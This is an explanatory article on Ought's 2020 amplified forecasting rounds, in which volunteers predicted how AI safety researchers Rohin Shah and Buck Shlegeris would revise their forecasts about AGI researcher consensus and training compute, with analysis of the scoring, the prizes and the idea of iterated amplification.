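# Ought's amplified forecasting experiment: predicting what a researcher would conclude after further study

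## The idea of forecasting a person's considered judgment

Amplified forecasting extends one person's forecast with other people's help. The person, called the target researcher, writes down a probability distribution for an uncertain quantity. Volunteers then post evidence and arguments, and predict what distribution the target researcher will hold after reading them. The research non-profit Ought tried this in mid-2020 with two researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Buck Shlegeris forecast how much computing power would go into the largest machine-learning training run before 2030. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, forecast when most researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would agree with the safety community's concerns.

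### Ought and Elicit in 2020

Ought wanted to make AI as useful for open-ended questions as it already was for tasks with clear measures of success. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives examples ranging from climate policy to the choice of a career. In a 2019 talk, Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, explained the main obstacle, which is that people who delegate such questions to an expert, human or machine, have trouble judging the advice. They often can't wait for the outcome, which may be ten years off and hard to interpret even then. They are also badly placed to check the expert's reasoning, because the expert knows much more than they do.

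Ought first pursued factored cognition, which Ought's *Progress Update Winter 2018* (2018) describes as splitting the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces, each of which a person can supervise without knowing the big picture. In the 2019 experiments, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts could read the whole review, one honest and one trying to get a wrong answer accepted. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new game of the same kind with a new judge. These games got very large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, and never reached an answer. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. In a later experiment, participants judged arguments one step at a time, and they disagreed so much about individual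 steps that Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and moved to judgmental forecasting, which relies on human intuition and qualitative beliefs where there is too little data to fit a statistical model. It gave its reasons in an October 2020 essay. Many decisions depend on a pair of forecasts. Whether to spend $10 million on advertising, for example, depends on expected revenue with and without the advertisements. Forecasting was also an acute case of the delegation problem. Training a model to imitate people probably won't take it far beyond human ability, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, needs those results sooner than a forecast about 2050 can provide them. Ought aimed to train machines to think as people would "if we knew more, were wiser, and had more time", but conceded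 that it had no compelling proposal for doing so on hard qualitative questions.

In 2020, Elicit, the tool Ought built for this work, was mainly a way to draw probability distributions. A user entered beliefs about particular ranges or percentiles, and Elicit plotted the curve and showed what else those beliefs implied, so the user could adjust them. It accepted overlapping and inconsistent entries, saved earlier versions and had space for notes. People did nearly all the thinking, but Ought planned for language models to take over more of it and eventually suggest whole breakdowns of a question. Elicit later became an assistant for finding and summarising academic papers and, according to Ought's *Updates* page, was spun off as an independent public benefit corporation.

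### Prior, posterior and considered judgment

A prior is what someone believes before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is what they believe after. Suppose a researcher's prior is a 20% chance that some event will happen before 2040, or odds of 1 to 4. She then reads a survey whose results she considers twice as likely if the event will happen by then as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds by two and gets 2 to 4, a posterior of about 33%. In Ought's rounds, nobody checks this arithmetic, and the posterior is whatever the researcher draws after reading.

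Suppose another forecaster thinks the right figure is 60% but expects the survey to move the researcher only as far as 30%. He predicts a posterior of 30%, which scores well because hers is 33%. If he had entered his own 60%, he would have scored badly whether or not the event happened. The same logic applied in the actual rounds, where the researcher and the forecasters worked with whole distributions.

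The posterior is supposed to measure Shah's considered judgment. In the competition post on the forum LessWrong, Ought framed this as something Shah wanted to know, namely what he would think if he had more evidence and more arguments but kept the principles of reasoning he was "unlikely to revise in the course of a comment thread". The condition about principles limits the scope of the exercise. Shah might learn from a thread about a survey he had missed or a route to consensus he hadn't thought of, but nobody expects the thread to change how he weighs evidence in general.

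Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a donor to Ought, uses the same phrase for something much stronger. In *Implementing our considered judgment* he imagines having a few days to answer a question, with access to an oracle that answers any related question with his own considered judgment, meaning whatever he would have concluded by the same process. If J is the oracle and R[J] is the set of answers he gives when he can consult J, then J reflects his considered judgment when J = R[J], meaning that further reflection would not change any answer. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J may randomise. Christiano's method for finding one assumes an extremely good prediction algorithm.

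Shah's round involves four distinct things. His first view is the distribution he drew in about 30 minutes from what he already knew. His view after a few hours' reading is the distribution he drew after going through the comments, a task for which Ought allowed two to five hours. His view after unlimited reflection is roughly Christiano's fixed point, the view he would reach if he could pursue every relevant question as far as it went. The truth is the year, if there is one, in which at least half of the leading AGI researchers both understand the main safety concerns and agree that some unsolved problem must be solved before anyone builds superintelligent AGI.

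Shah may read for five hours and still miss a fact that would have changed his mind, so the measured posterior is only a stand-in for his considered judgment, even in the modest sense. Unlimited reflection doesn't guarantee the truth either. Christiano gives the example of a four-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He thinks adults may be in a better position because they know to ask how they should approach a question. But he accepts that reflection can't supply missing facts. For example, nobody can work out exactly what Mars weighs without the relevant measurements. Some of the facts needed to predict a date decades ahead don't exist yet.

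### What a score can and cannot show

A researcher's view after a few hours' reading is useful to forecast because forecasters don't know it when they predict but can learn it soon afterwards. The forecasting site Metaculus opened the question about Shlegeris, *Amplified forecasting* (2020), on 30 June 2020 and scheduled its resolution for 26 July, although the training run in question could come as late as 2029. Waiting for the event in Shah's question would be hopeless, since he initially gave it only about a 35% chance of happening within twenty years and put another 35% on it happening after 2100 or never. Forecasters who predict his opinion instead can check their predictions within weeks.

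The drawback is that the score measures the distance between two opinions. If a persuasive but mistaken argument in a comment thread convinces the researcher, a forecaster who expected this will beat one who expected the researcher to spot the mistake. Mistakes that the researcher and the forecasters share don't worsen anyone's score. Treating a good score as a sign of a good forecast of the world requires assuming that reading made the researcher's view more accurate, which the round doesn't test.

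Questions with known answers provide some evidence for that assumption. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Participants compared rough numerical quantities, such as the weight of a blue whale against 50,000 kg, or judged whether politicians' statements were true. For the numerical questions, each person had 15 seconds to give a first probability, then another 60 seconds and another 180 seconds to revise it. The slow judgments were significantly more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the team had expected. This result may not carry over to an afternoon spent reading arguments about AI, which is very different from a few minutes of mental arithmetic.

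The project mainly aimed to predict the slow judgments from the fast ones by machine learning, which makes it a close precursor of amplified forecasting. It largely failed at this. Evans and colleagues found that differences between people were hard to tell apart from noise, so the algorithms could not learn how a given person tended to respond. This is a reason to doubt that an individual's change of mind can be forecast, but Shah's forecasters had much more information about him. The median participant in the 2018 study answered five questions of each kind, while Shah published a regular newsletter on AI alignment and posted the reasoning behind his prior in the thread.

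### Amplification and distillation

The word "amplify" in Ought's competition echoes Christiano's work on training AI systems for tasks that people cannot judge directly. *Capability amplification* (2016) proposes finding a procedure that turns any weak way of answering questions into a better one, to avoid having to define good behaviour explicitly. Such a procedure usually takes more time and applies the weak method many times. For example, a system may be unable to tell whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A person can ask it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together they have answered a question that the system could not answer alone. Christiano suggested studying the case where the weak reasoner is a person thinking for an hour.

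Amplified reasoning is slow, so distillation trains a fast predictor to give the slow process's answer immediately. Christiano's model for this, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), is DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests moves immediately, and it uses that network to guide a 1,600-step search before it plays. Its designers train the network to predict the move the search will choose. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better moves to predict. A guest post summarising Christiano's scheme named the loop *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*.

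*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the fullest technical version of the idea, which one of the two target researchers therefore helped to develop. It calls the human expert H and the learning system X. H takes a question, puts a series of subquestions to X, and combines the replies into an answer. A second model learns to imitate H's part and works with X to answer many more questions, which saves the human most of the labour. X then trains on those questions and answers, learning to reply in one step. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. Once X learns to answer easy questions, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer in turn.

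Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. X learned almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a problem down, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of solved examples. Because a hand-written algorithm took the human's place throughout, they say the results don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

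Shah's round fits this scheme fairly well. Shah working alone for half an hour is the weak reasoner, Shah with the comments and several more hours is the amplified reasoner, and the forecasters who predict where he will end up are the fast predictor. The intended use also has a counterpart in Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment*, where the machine consults a human on 1% of questions and otherwise predicts what the human would have said. Ought imagined a researcher who studies the arguments properly one time in ten and otherwise skims the main points and adopts the predicted posterior. Ought compared the project with an earlier study in which forecasters predicted the conclusions of the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand.

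The experiment differs from Christiano's scheme in several ways, some of which matter for interpreting the results. Nobody trained a system to predict Shah, though a volunteer may have learned something about him from taking part. In Christiano's scheme, the improved predictor becomes the human's new assistant, and the gains are supposed to build up as this loop repeats, but Ought ran only one round. Shah also didn't direct his helpers as H directs X. He stayed out of the thread until the competition had closed, so he could not ask for the subquestion he most needed answered.

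The biggest difference is in the helpers. Christiano and colleagues see an advantage in training every copy of X only to solve the problem it is given, because this removes the incentives, politics and conflicting preferences that trouble human organisations. Shah's volunteers had their own opinions about AI researchers, and each could compete for two prizes from Ought, one for changing his mind and one for predicting his final view.

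## The questions, rules and prizes of the two rounds

### The Shlegeris round

The round about Buck Shlegeris came first, and little record of it survives. Metaculus asked forecasters to predict Shlegeris's "informed prediction" of the compute figure, and 23 people entered forecasts before the question closed on 8 July 2020. Their combined forecast had a median of 12.3 and gave a 50% chance to a figure between the quartiles, 9.0 and 16.4. It gave a 6.2% chance to a figure above 30, the top of the scale.

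The Metaculus entry gives no unit for these numbers, so they can't be converted into an amount of computing. It lists the result as "Ambiguous" and gives no reason. There is no known matching thread on LessWrong, and no known account of what Shlegeris believed before or after the round. The 23 forecasts are therefore no evidence about whether outsiders can predict a researcher's view, because there is no answer to compare them with.

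Forecasters in the two rounds also seem to have been predicting different things. The Metaculus question apparently asked for a single number, such as Shlegeris's median, and each forecaster's distribution reflected their uncertainty about that number. In Shah's round, forecasters had to predict a whole distribution, including how unsure he would be.

### Timetable and entry rules for Shah's round

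Andreas Stuhlmüller posted the Shah competition on LessWrong, under the name stuhlmueller, on 21 July 2020. Shah had already spent his half hour on a prior, and forecasters could see the curve and his notes. The competition closed on Friday 31 July. Shah was staying out of the thread until then, so he told anyone unsure how to read the question to assume whatever they thought he would assume, though they could argue for a particular interpretation.

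Ought told people to have "a low bar for making predictions". To enter, they drew a predicted posterior in Elicit, saved it as a snapshot and pasted the link into a comment, with or without reasons. They could also post a curve of their own beliefs if they labelled it as their own, but Ought would not score it. Ought's staff and an intern could not win prizes but did post arguments, so some of what Shah read came from the organisers.

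At the same time, Ought was trying a simpler kind of delegation. In *Delegate a forecast* (2020), its staff offered to spend up to an hour forecasting any continuous quantity a reader cared about, such as a start-up's revenue or the arrival date of a baby's passport. The staff gave their own view of the question, whereas Shah's volunteers also had to work out what Shah would make of the evidence.

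### The question about AGI researchers

Shah chose the question because he thought any realistic plan for deploying AI safely needs prestigious researchers to agree that the risk is real. A company will pay the extra cost of a safer technique only if its decision-makers think it necessary, and its senior researchers influence what they think. Governments will probably defer to prestigious experts too. He limited the question to AGI researchers because a company that knows it can build AGI will probably ignore people who think it can't. He was more interested in what influences the date than in the date itself.

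The question imagines that Shah talks every year to 2,000 top AI researchers: the 1,000 best paid in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. He doesn't explain safety to them, though he may steer the conversation towards it. He then answers yes or no to three things about each person:

- **Relevance:** is the person's work related to AGI? Work on AGI safety counts.
- **Understanding:** does the person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
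- **Agreement:** does the person agree that at least one concern is still unsolved, and that "we should not build superintelligent AGI until we do solve it"?

Shah divides the number of people with three yeses by the number who pass the relevance test. The forecast is for the year in which this fraction reaches one half. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 do AGI-related work, 500 of those understand the concerns, and 350 of the 500 agree. The fraction is 350 out of 800, or about 44%, which is below one half. The other 1,200 researchers don't affect the result, but an AGI researcher who has never heard of the concerns lowers the fraction as much as one who rejects them.

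Shah also said that if he ran the understanding test in 2020, he would want people to know about reward gaming, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. They would also need to know about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources, and to understand why it is hard to teach a machine what people value. He would not ask about wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal, because he wasn't convinced it was worth worrying about. He would also leave out inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained system ends up pursuing the goal its designers trained it on, because the safety community had not settled how important it was.

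If the fraction never reaches one half, the answer counts as "after 2100". That category also covers a majority that forms in 2130, so it groups late agreement with scenarios where a superintelligent AGI kills everyone before a majority forms, or is so benevolent that everyone concludes there was nothing to worry about. One participant asked what would happen if AGI arrived within ten years and researchers were still around to have opinions. Another pointed out that the agreement test concerns superintelligent AGI. A majority could still form after AGI arrives but before it becomes superintelligent.

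### Disputes over the wording

The fraction was easy to misread. One participant went through the 20 most-cited AI researchers, guessed that about nine met Shah's criterion and that seven of those nine would pass the agreement test, and gave a 65% chance that the threshold would be met within the first couple of years. The participant then realized they had divided by the number of people who understood the concerns, while Shah would divide by everyone doing AGI-related work. In the example above, this error turns 44% into 70%. After correcting it, the participant estimated that the current fraction was about a third.

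The same participant was unsure how broadly Shah would read "related to AGI". A narrow reading would exclude many people who work on language processing. The participant gave a 75% chance that Shah would include groups such as the team behind OpenAI's GPT models, and Shah later confirmed that he read the phrase broadly.

In the most serious complaint, a commenter pointed out that "build superintelligent AGI" could mean anything from working on foundational theory to finishing the last phase of training on a working system. If theory counts, almost nobody will pass the agreement test, because AGI researchers outside safety would have to admit that their own work is irresponsible. If only the last phase of training counts, the commenter expected well over half to agree already. Agreement is easy if researchers can decide for themselves what counts as building, since they can always say that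 the time to solve the safety problems is later, but hard if they have to share Shah's definition. The commenter didn't think the question was useful until somebody clarified the phrase.

Shah answered that he had meant something closer to "finishing the final phase of training on a fully functional AGI implementation". An Ought staff member then asked about a researcher who thinks some concerns remain but wants to move forward cautiously. Shah said this was probably a yes, though he might ask the researcher a clearer hypothetical question, such as whether a team should go ahead with a training run that it believes would produce AGI.

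These answers came after the competition had closed, so forecasters had to guess them. This probably did little harm to the contest, because forecasters were predicting Shah's distribution and only his reading of the words could affect it. It matters more to anyone using the forecast to learn about the field. On Shah's reading, a researcher can pass the agreement test without changing their present work, so majority agreement might have less practical effect than the phrase "agree with safety concerns" suggests.

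### The two prizes

Ought offered two prizes of $200 each, as Amazon gift cards. The prediction prize was for the snapshot closest to Shah's posterior, which Ought would judge by estimating the KL divergence between the two distributions. If P and Q are distributions over the same set of date ranges, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log [P(i) / Q(i)]

where the sum runs over all the ranges i. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It also depends on which one comes first, and Ought's post doesn't state the direction. In the usual one, P would be Shah's posterior and Q the forecaster's prediction. An entrant then loses heavily by giving a tiny probability to a range that Shah takes seriously. In the other direction, the heavy penalty is for putting a lot of probability where Shah puts very little.

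The choice can decide who wins. The table uses invented figures for a posterior and two entries, with natural logarithms.

| | Before 2030 | 2030–2100 | After 2100 or never | D(Shah‖entry) | D(entry‖Shah) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's posterior | 10% | 50% | 40% | – | – |
| Entry A | 1% | 55% | 44% | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| Entry B | 25% | 40% | 35% | 0.073 | 0.093 |

Entry B wins in the usual direction because A gave only 1% to a range that Shah put at 10%, but A wins if the direction is reversed. Entrants in the real contest had some reason to care about the direction, since they disagreed a good deal about the first few years.

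For the comment prize, Shah was to rate each comment from 0 to 5 by how much its reasoning had changed his thinking. Ought would then draw one winner at random, with chances proportional to the ratings. For example, three comments rated 5, 3 and 1 would have chances of about 56%, 33% and 11%, and would win about $111, $67 and $22 on average. A fourth comment rated 5 would reduce the first comment's chance to about 36%.

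This kind of lottery gives people a reason to post a modest but useful point even when someone else has already made a better one. A flaw is that each comment is rated separately, so someone with an argument worth a 4 might do better to split it into two comments worth 3 each.

### Playing to win

The prediction prize was less forgiving, since only the closest entry won anything. One participant said the snapshot they entered was not quite their best guess at Shah's posterior. They were trying to maximise their chance of coming first while spending little time on the contest, which they distinguished from maximising expected accuracy.

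The entry with the lowest expected divergence can easily differ from the one most likely to win the prize. Suppose a forecaster thinks Shah is equally likely to end up giving 2% or 10% to the possibility that a majority already agrees. If Ought computes the divergence in the usual direction, the entry with the lowest expected divergence is the average of the posteriors she considers possible, so she should enter 6%. But if one rival has entered very close to 2% and another very close to 10%, 6% will lose whichever figure Shah settles on. To have a chance at the $200, she has to move her entry towards one of the two outcomes.

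This is a problem for what Ought wanted to learn, because an entry adjusted to beat the competition is a poor candidate for a researcher's new view. Ought could have reduced the problem by using a lottery here too, with more tickets for more accurate entries, so that a cautious and accurate forecast would still have a fair chance of winning.

The same participant did take care to predict Shah's view rather than give their own. Their final snapshot put 5% on a majority already existing, although their own figure was 10%, because Shah seemed unlikely to change his mind much. The participant thought other entrants were neglecting this distinction, and that some of those entrants' snapshots predicted implausibly large changes.

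A participant called Gurkenglas also noted that the rules encouraged people to enter as late as possible, in an exchange with Amanda Ngo of Ought that LessWrong preserves in *All of Amandango's Comments + Replies*. A late entrant can read everyone else's comments and can copy a rival's forecast with a slight change, benefiting from the rival's work while adding almost nothing to it. For example, if the leading entry gives 40% to "after 2100" and the newcomer suspects that Shah will go lower, the newcomer can submit an otherwise identical curve with 39% there and beat the leading entry if the suspicion is right.

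Ngo replied that people could post as many snapshots as they liked. Ought would score the latest one, or whichever one the entrant named as final. This was sensible because Shah's posterior depended on every comment in the thread, including any posted on the last day. Without revisions, forecasters would have had to predict the effect of arguments nobody had made yet. Posting early no longer committed anyone to an early guess, but the last person to revise still had the advantage, and anyone who posted a careful forecast on the first day gave their rivals ten days to study it.

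Entrants could also affect the outcome they were predicting. The participant who had surveyed the 20 most-cited researchers saw that the resulting curve was far from everyone else's, and guessed it had a one in three chance of carrying significant weight with Shah. Forecasters in that position have to predict the effect of their own argument, and could win both prizes by persuading Shah to adopt the curve they had already submitted. The $200 at stake gave entrants little temptation to argue insincerely. Larger prizes would make it harder to let the same people both advise the researcher and bet on the researcher's conclusion.

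## How Shah changed his view and how well it was predicted

### Shah's prior

Shah expected AGI researchers to change their minds after a warning shot, meaning an AI failure or demonstration striking enough to make people take the risk seriously. In the notes he wrote during his half hour and later posted in Ought's thread, he guessed a median of 20 years until AI could reason at roughly human level. He thought a significant warning shot would probably come a few years before that, and agreement would then take another 1 to 10 years to spread through the field. For example, if the warning shot comes in year 16 and agreement takes five years, a majority forms in year 21. He therefore also estimated a median of about 20 years until a majority agreed.

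Shah admitted his evidence that agreement can spread quickly was thin. He pointed to the fairly large effect of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and to how fast fairness and bias had become mainstream topics.

He then considered how a majority might fail to form. He gave a 10% chance that there would be no significant warning shot before superintelligent AI, either because progress is too sudden or because safety techniques work well until AGI and then stop working. He gave another 15% to researchers not responding, or taking forever to agree, for a total of 25% on "never". He added 10% for other delays, such as AGI arriving after 2100, which brought the "after 2100 or never" category to 35%.

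The 20-year median applies only to the 75% of cases in which a majority ever forms. Half of 75% is 37.5%, which Shah rounded to 35% for the next 20 years. He assigned 30% to the period from then until 2100. His median across all cases, including "never", is well after 2040. He gave only 0.1% to a majority already agreeing. He then adjusted the curve in Elicit until it fitted these figures and looked roughly lognormal, with an early peak and a long tail.

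### The posterior

After reading the thread, Shah put 3% on a majority already agreeing and 40% on a majority forming after 2100 or never. That leaves 57% for the years in between, down from about 65%.

Ought described the new distribution as "a bit more optimistic than his prior and more uncertain". It is clearly more uncertain. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, rises from about 0.65 to 0.79, calculated over these three categories with natural logarithms.

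The first part is harder to reconcile with the figures, because the chance of a majority by 2100 fell from 65% to 60%, but the chance that one already existed rose thirtyfold. On a plot of the probability that a majority has formed by each date, the posterior line starts above the prior line and ends below it, so Shah became more optimistic about dates before the lines cross and more pessimistic about dates after. Shah, who had seen the whole curve, also called the change a bit more optimistic in his Alignment Newsletter of 5 August 2020. He may have moved probability to earlier dates within the 57%, but the two published figures can't confirm that.

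Part of the rise from 0.1% to 3% was a correction. A commenter doubted that Shah knew enough to be so sure, and mentioned their own experiments, in which "I'd be very surprised if I were wrong" had translated to about 95% confidence. Shah agreed that 0.1% was far too confident. He remembered meaning to put 1% on "already happened", but when he reread his notes he found 0.1% and couldn't explain it. If 1% was his real view, the rise from 0.1% to 1% restored what he already believed, and the arguments in the thread only tripled his estimate.

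### The arguments that moved him

After the competition closed, Shah replied to many of the comments and often noted whether a point was new to him. In the Alignment Newsletter, he summarized the effect on his view as several small updates towards optimism and one medium-sized update towards pessimism.

The medium-sized update came from Ethan Perez, who argued that agreement with safety concerns depends heavily on whether someone works on reinforcement learning. Failures such as reward gaming are easy to demonstrate in that field, and many scientists at DeepMind and OpenAI took the concerns seriously. Perez saw almost no understanding of them among language researchers. He looked through the 100 most-cited language researchers and recognised one who was probably sympathetic, and he found a similar result for computer vision. He expected more than half of AGI-related researchers to keep working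 outside reinforcement learning, so a majority could agree with the concerns only if many of these researchers did. Convincing them would probably take a demonstration with systems close to AGI, and he thought Shah should move his whole distribution about five years later.

Shah called this an important point that he hadn't considered. He agreed that it lowered the chance of a majority in the next 5 to 10 years, but he rejected the five-year shift. He expected that the fields leading towards AGI would become clearer over time and that people would fit the safety arguments to those fields.

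In another comment, Benjamin Rachbach, who worked at Ought, listed reasons why a majority might not form by 2100. He gave 50% to a global catastrophe coming first, 30% to AGI succeeding without a majority, and smaller figures to slow progress, a change of paradigm and other causes. These overlap, and his overall figure was 60%. Shah thought 10% was closer for the catastrophe, but the list was still part of why he raised his figure for "after 2100 or never".

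Shah's memory of his own prior may also have shifted. In the newsletter he cites a global catastrophe as one reason for his original 25% on "never", but in his July notes he mentions no catastrophe except a possible fast takeoff. He may have had it in mind all along, since the question's wording covered an AGI that kills everyone. Still, the discrepancy is a reason for some caution when people say, after reading a thread, what they had already considered.

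Jacob Pfau, the participant who had gone through the 20 most-cited researchers, made a new argument for optimism. People often ask prominent researchers for their opinion of AI safety, which gives the researchers a reason to read about it. This moved Shah slightly towards an earlier date, though he doubted it was a major factor. Someone else gave four reasons for optimism, and Shah said the only new one was that younger researchers seem more likely to be concerned.

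### Arguments he had already considered

Several participants thought a majority might already exist. One argued that limiting the question to AGI researchers excludes most of the mainstream field, and that people tend to overestimate how ignorant outsiders are. The same participant expected that anyone who accepted there were problems would readily agree that they should be solved first, since most AGI researchers assume they will be anyway.

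Shah had already thought of most of this. He changed his view a little, mainly because the commenter and another person who agreed both dealt with more AGI researchers than he did. He didn't change it further because he couldn't tell whether they thought most AGI researchers understood all the concerns he had listed or only reward gaming.

He also explained why familiar arguments were hard to use. If someone repeats a consideration he has already counted and tells him to move in some direction, he can't tell how far to go. It would have been easier if they had given the absolute probability they drew from it. Suppose he has taken the restriction to AGI researchers into account and arrived at 1%. He has no reason to change his estimate if a commenter with better contacts says only that the restriction matters a lot, but if the commenter says it leads them to 15%, he learns that they give it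 much more weight and can move part of the way. One participant suggested that everyone who had thought about the question should forecast what Shah's survey would find if he ran it that day, which would have given him such numbers.

Published surveys had little effect. One commenter cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which 36% of 72 people at AGI workshops expected human-level machine intelligence to be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Shah replied that many people favour caution about any very important technology without understanding the particular risks. An intern at Ought cited a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In it, 70% thought that Stuart Russell's argument about the dangers of advanced AI raised at least a moderately important problem, but only 8.4% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems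 in the field. The intern considered the understanding test a bigger obstacle than the agreement test, and Shah agreed, but the surveys provide very little information about understanding.

Another participant made a purely historical estimate using Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has failed to happen in each of *n* years, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next year. There had been 64 years without a majority since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, so the rule gives 1/66 for the next year and about 24% for the next 20 years. Shah replied that one could as easily start in 2014, with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which felt to Shah like the first real attempt to reach the AI community. Six years without a majority gives 1/8 for the next year and about 74% for the next 20. Because two reasonable starting dates gave such different results, the rule was unlikely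 to move Shah from his 35%.

The same participant argued that a forecast on a question this fuzzy should have long tails, meaning more probability on extreme outcomes, and Shah agreed. His distribution moved in that direction, though he didn't say how much of the change came from this argument.

Pfau won Ought's comment prize, though by Shah's own account, Perez's argument changed his mind more. The prize was awarded by weighted lottery, so the winning comment was not necessarily the one that influenced Shah most.

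### How Perez predicted the posterior

Perez won the other prize, for the most accurate prediction, with a simple method. He divided the future into five ranges and multiplied Shah's prior in each range by a factor, and Elicit rescaled the results to total 100%. The table applies his factors to an illustrative prior that fits the figures in Shah's notes.

| Range | Illustrative prior | Perez's factor | Product | After rescaling |
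|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 1% | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9% |
| 2023–2032 | 16% | 1.2 | 19.2 | 18.8% |
| 2033–2040 | 18% | 1.15 | 20.7 | 20.2% |
| 2041–2099 | 30% | 0.9 | 27.0 | 26.4% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 35% | 0.9 | 31.5 | 30.8% |

The products add up to 102.4, so rescaling means dividing each of them by 1.024.

Perez started by assuming that Shah wouldn't change his mind much. He then chose the factors by looking at how many comments supported a change in each direction and how many upvotes they had. Many highly rated comments said that Shah's figure for the first couple of years was too low, so Perez gave that range a factor of 4. He set aside his own view that his point about reinforcement learning outweighed at least some of the optimistic arguments, and predicted that Shah would become more optimistic because nearly everyone else in the thread was.

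This worked for the earliest range but not for the last one. In the illustration, the probability of "2100 or later, or never" falls from 35% to about 31%, while Shah raised his to 40%. According to Ought, the other entrants lowered this figure more than Perez did, so his forecast was the closest on this part of the distribution.

Comment and vote counts don't measure how new a point was to Shah. One person's new point could move him much more than a point that ten people made but that he had considered before the contest began. Upvotes show what readers of the thread liked, and most of those readers didn't know what was new to Shah. Perez probably underestimated the effect of his own comment because he didn't know either.

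### Comparison with predicting no change

A forecast of Shah's posterior is only useful if it beats a copy of his prior, which anyone could have entered without effort. Ought's announcement doesn't include the entrants' scores or a score for predicting no change, but a rough comparison is possible using three categories. Shah's posterior is 3% for already true, 57% for true by 2100, and 40% for later or never.

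The figures below are reconstructed from the published numbers and are not Ought's scores. They are KL divergences calculated with natural logarithms, so lower is better, with Perez's factor of 4 applied to "already true". The first two rows start from the 0.1% in Shah's notes, and the last two start from the 1% he remembered intending.

| Forecast | Already true | By 2100 | Later or never | D(Shah‖forecast) | D(forecast‖Shah) |
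|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, from 0.1% | 0.1% | 64.9% | 35.0% | 0.081 | 0.034 |
| Perez's factors, from 0.1% | 0.4% | 68.8% | 30.8% | 0.059 | 0.041 |
| No change, from 1% | 1.0% | 64.0% | 35.0% | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Perez's factors, from 1% | 3.9% | 65.3% | 30.8% | 0.019 | 0.019 |

With a starting value of 0.1% for "already true", Perez's prediction beats predicting no change in the usual direction, with Shah's posterior first, because Perez's 0.4% is closer to Shah's 3%. In the reverse direction, predicting no change does better because the last category matters more and Perez moved it the wrong way.

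If the prior was really 1%, Perez's lead in the usual direction almost disappears, so most of his advantage in this reconstruction comes from Shah's odd 0.1%.

The table's three categories are too coarse to show whether Perez's prediction was closer than a copy of Shah's prior would have been. Ought compared whole curves, and Perez also predicted that probability would move from the second half of the century to the 2020s and 2030s. If Shah did move it that way, Perez was right about a shift that the table doesn't measure. His prize shows that he came closer than the other entrants, which is easier than beating a copy of the prior.

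Predicting no change would have been badly wrong in the earlier round, whose outcome Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter. Shlegeris had quickly extrapolated an existing trend in computing and reached a median of about 10^13 petaflop/s-days for the largest training run before 2030. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day. Commenters pointed out that the trend depended on rapidly growing spending, which would reach implausible sums by 2030. Using the reasoning in the prize-winning comment, Shah estimated that even a trillion-dollar run would reach only about 10^11 petaflop/s-days. Shlegeris cut his median by a factor of about 10,000, to around 10^9.

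The Metaculus forecasters may have missed most of this. If their figures are powers of ten in petaflop/s-days, which is a guess, their median of 12.3 means they expected Shlegeris to stay close to his prior of 13, and his actual answer of 9 was at the very bottom of the range they gave a 50% chance. Perez's assumption that a researcher won't change their view much worked well for Shah, who had already thought about most of what was in the thread, but it would have worked poorly for Shlegeris, whose prior relied on a trend that one calculation about money could undermine.

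## Whether a predicted conclusion can replace the researcher's own study

### The one-in-ten plan

Under the plan in Ought's *Competition amplify Rohin's prediction on AGI researchers*, volunteers would forecast on every question, but Shah would study only one in ten himself. For the rest, he would skim the arguments and adopt the predicted posterior.

Suppose the researcher has ten questions and a full study takes 3.5 hours, the middle of the two to five hours Ought allowed. Studying all ten would take 35 hours. Under the plan, he would spend 5 hours on priors (half an hour each), 3.5 hours on the one full study and 4.5 hours skimming the other nine, assuming half an hour per skim. That makes 13 hours, so he saves 22. He would save only 8.5 hours if a full study takes two hours, and 35.5 if it takes five.

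The forecasters could easily spend more time than they save. If ten people each spend an hour on every question, they spend 100 hours to save Shah 22. One entrant in his round reported spending 25 minutes, and at that pace ten people would still spend about 42 hours. The plan therefore makes sense only if Shah's time is worth much more than the volunteers', or if the volunteers would enjoy taking part anyway.

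Prizes add to the cost. Ought paid $400 in prizes for one question. If only one question in ten earned a prize, Ought would have to offer about $4,000 for that question to keep the expected reward the same, or about $180 for each hour Shah saves.

The forecasters also mustn't know which question Shah will study. Suppose a volunteer has five hours for ten questions. If she knows Shah will check the seventh, she should spend all five hours on it. She will score well, but her score won't measure the quality of the nine forecasts he adopts unchecked. If he might check any of the ten, she has a reason to work on them all, and her score is a fair sample of her work. The question also has to be drawn at random. If Shah checked only the forecasts that looked odd to him, a lazy forecaster could avoid a check by copying Shah's prior.

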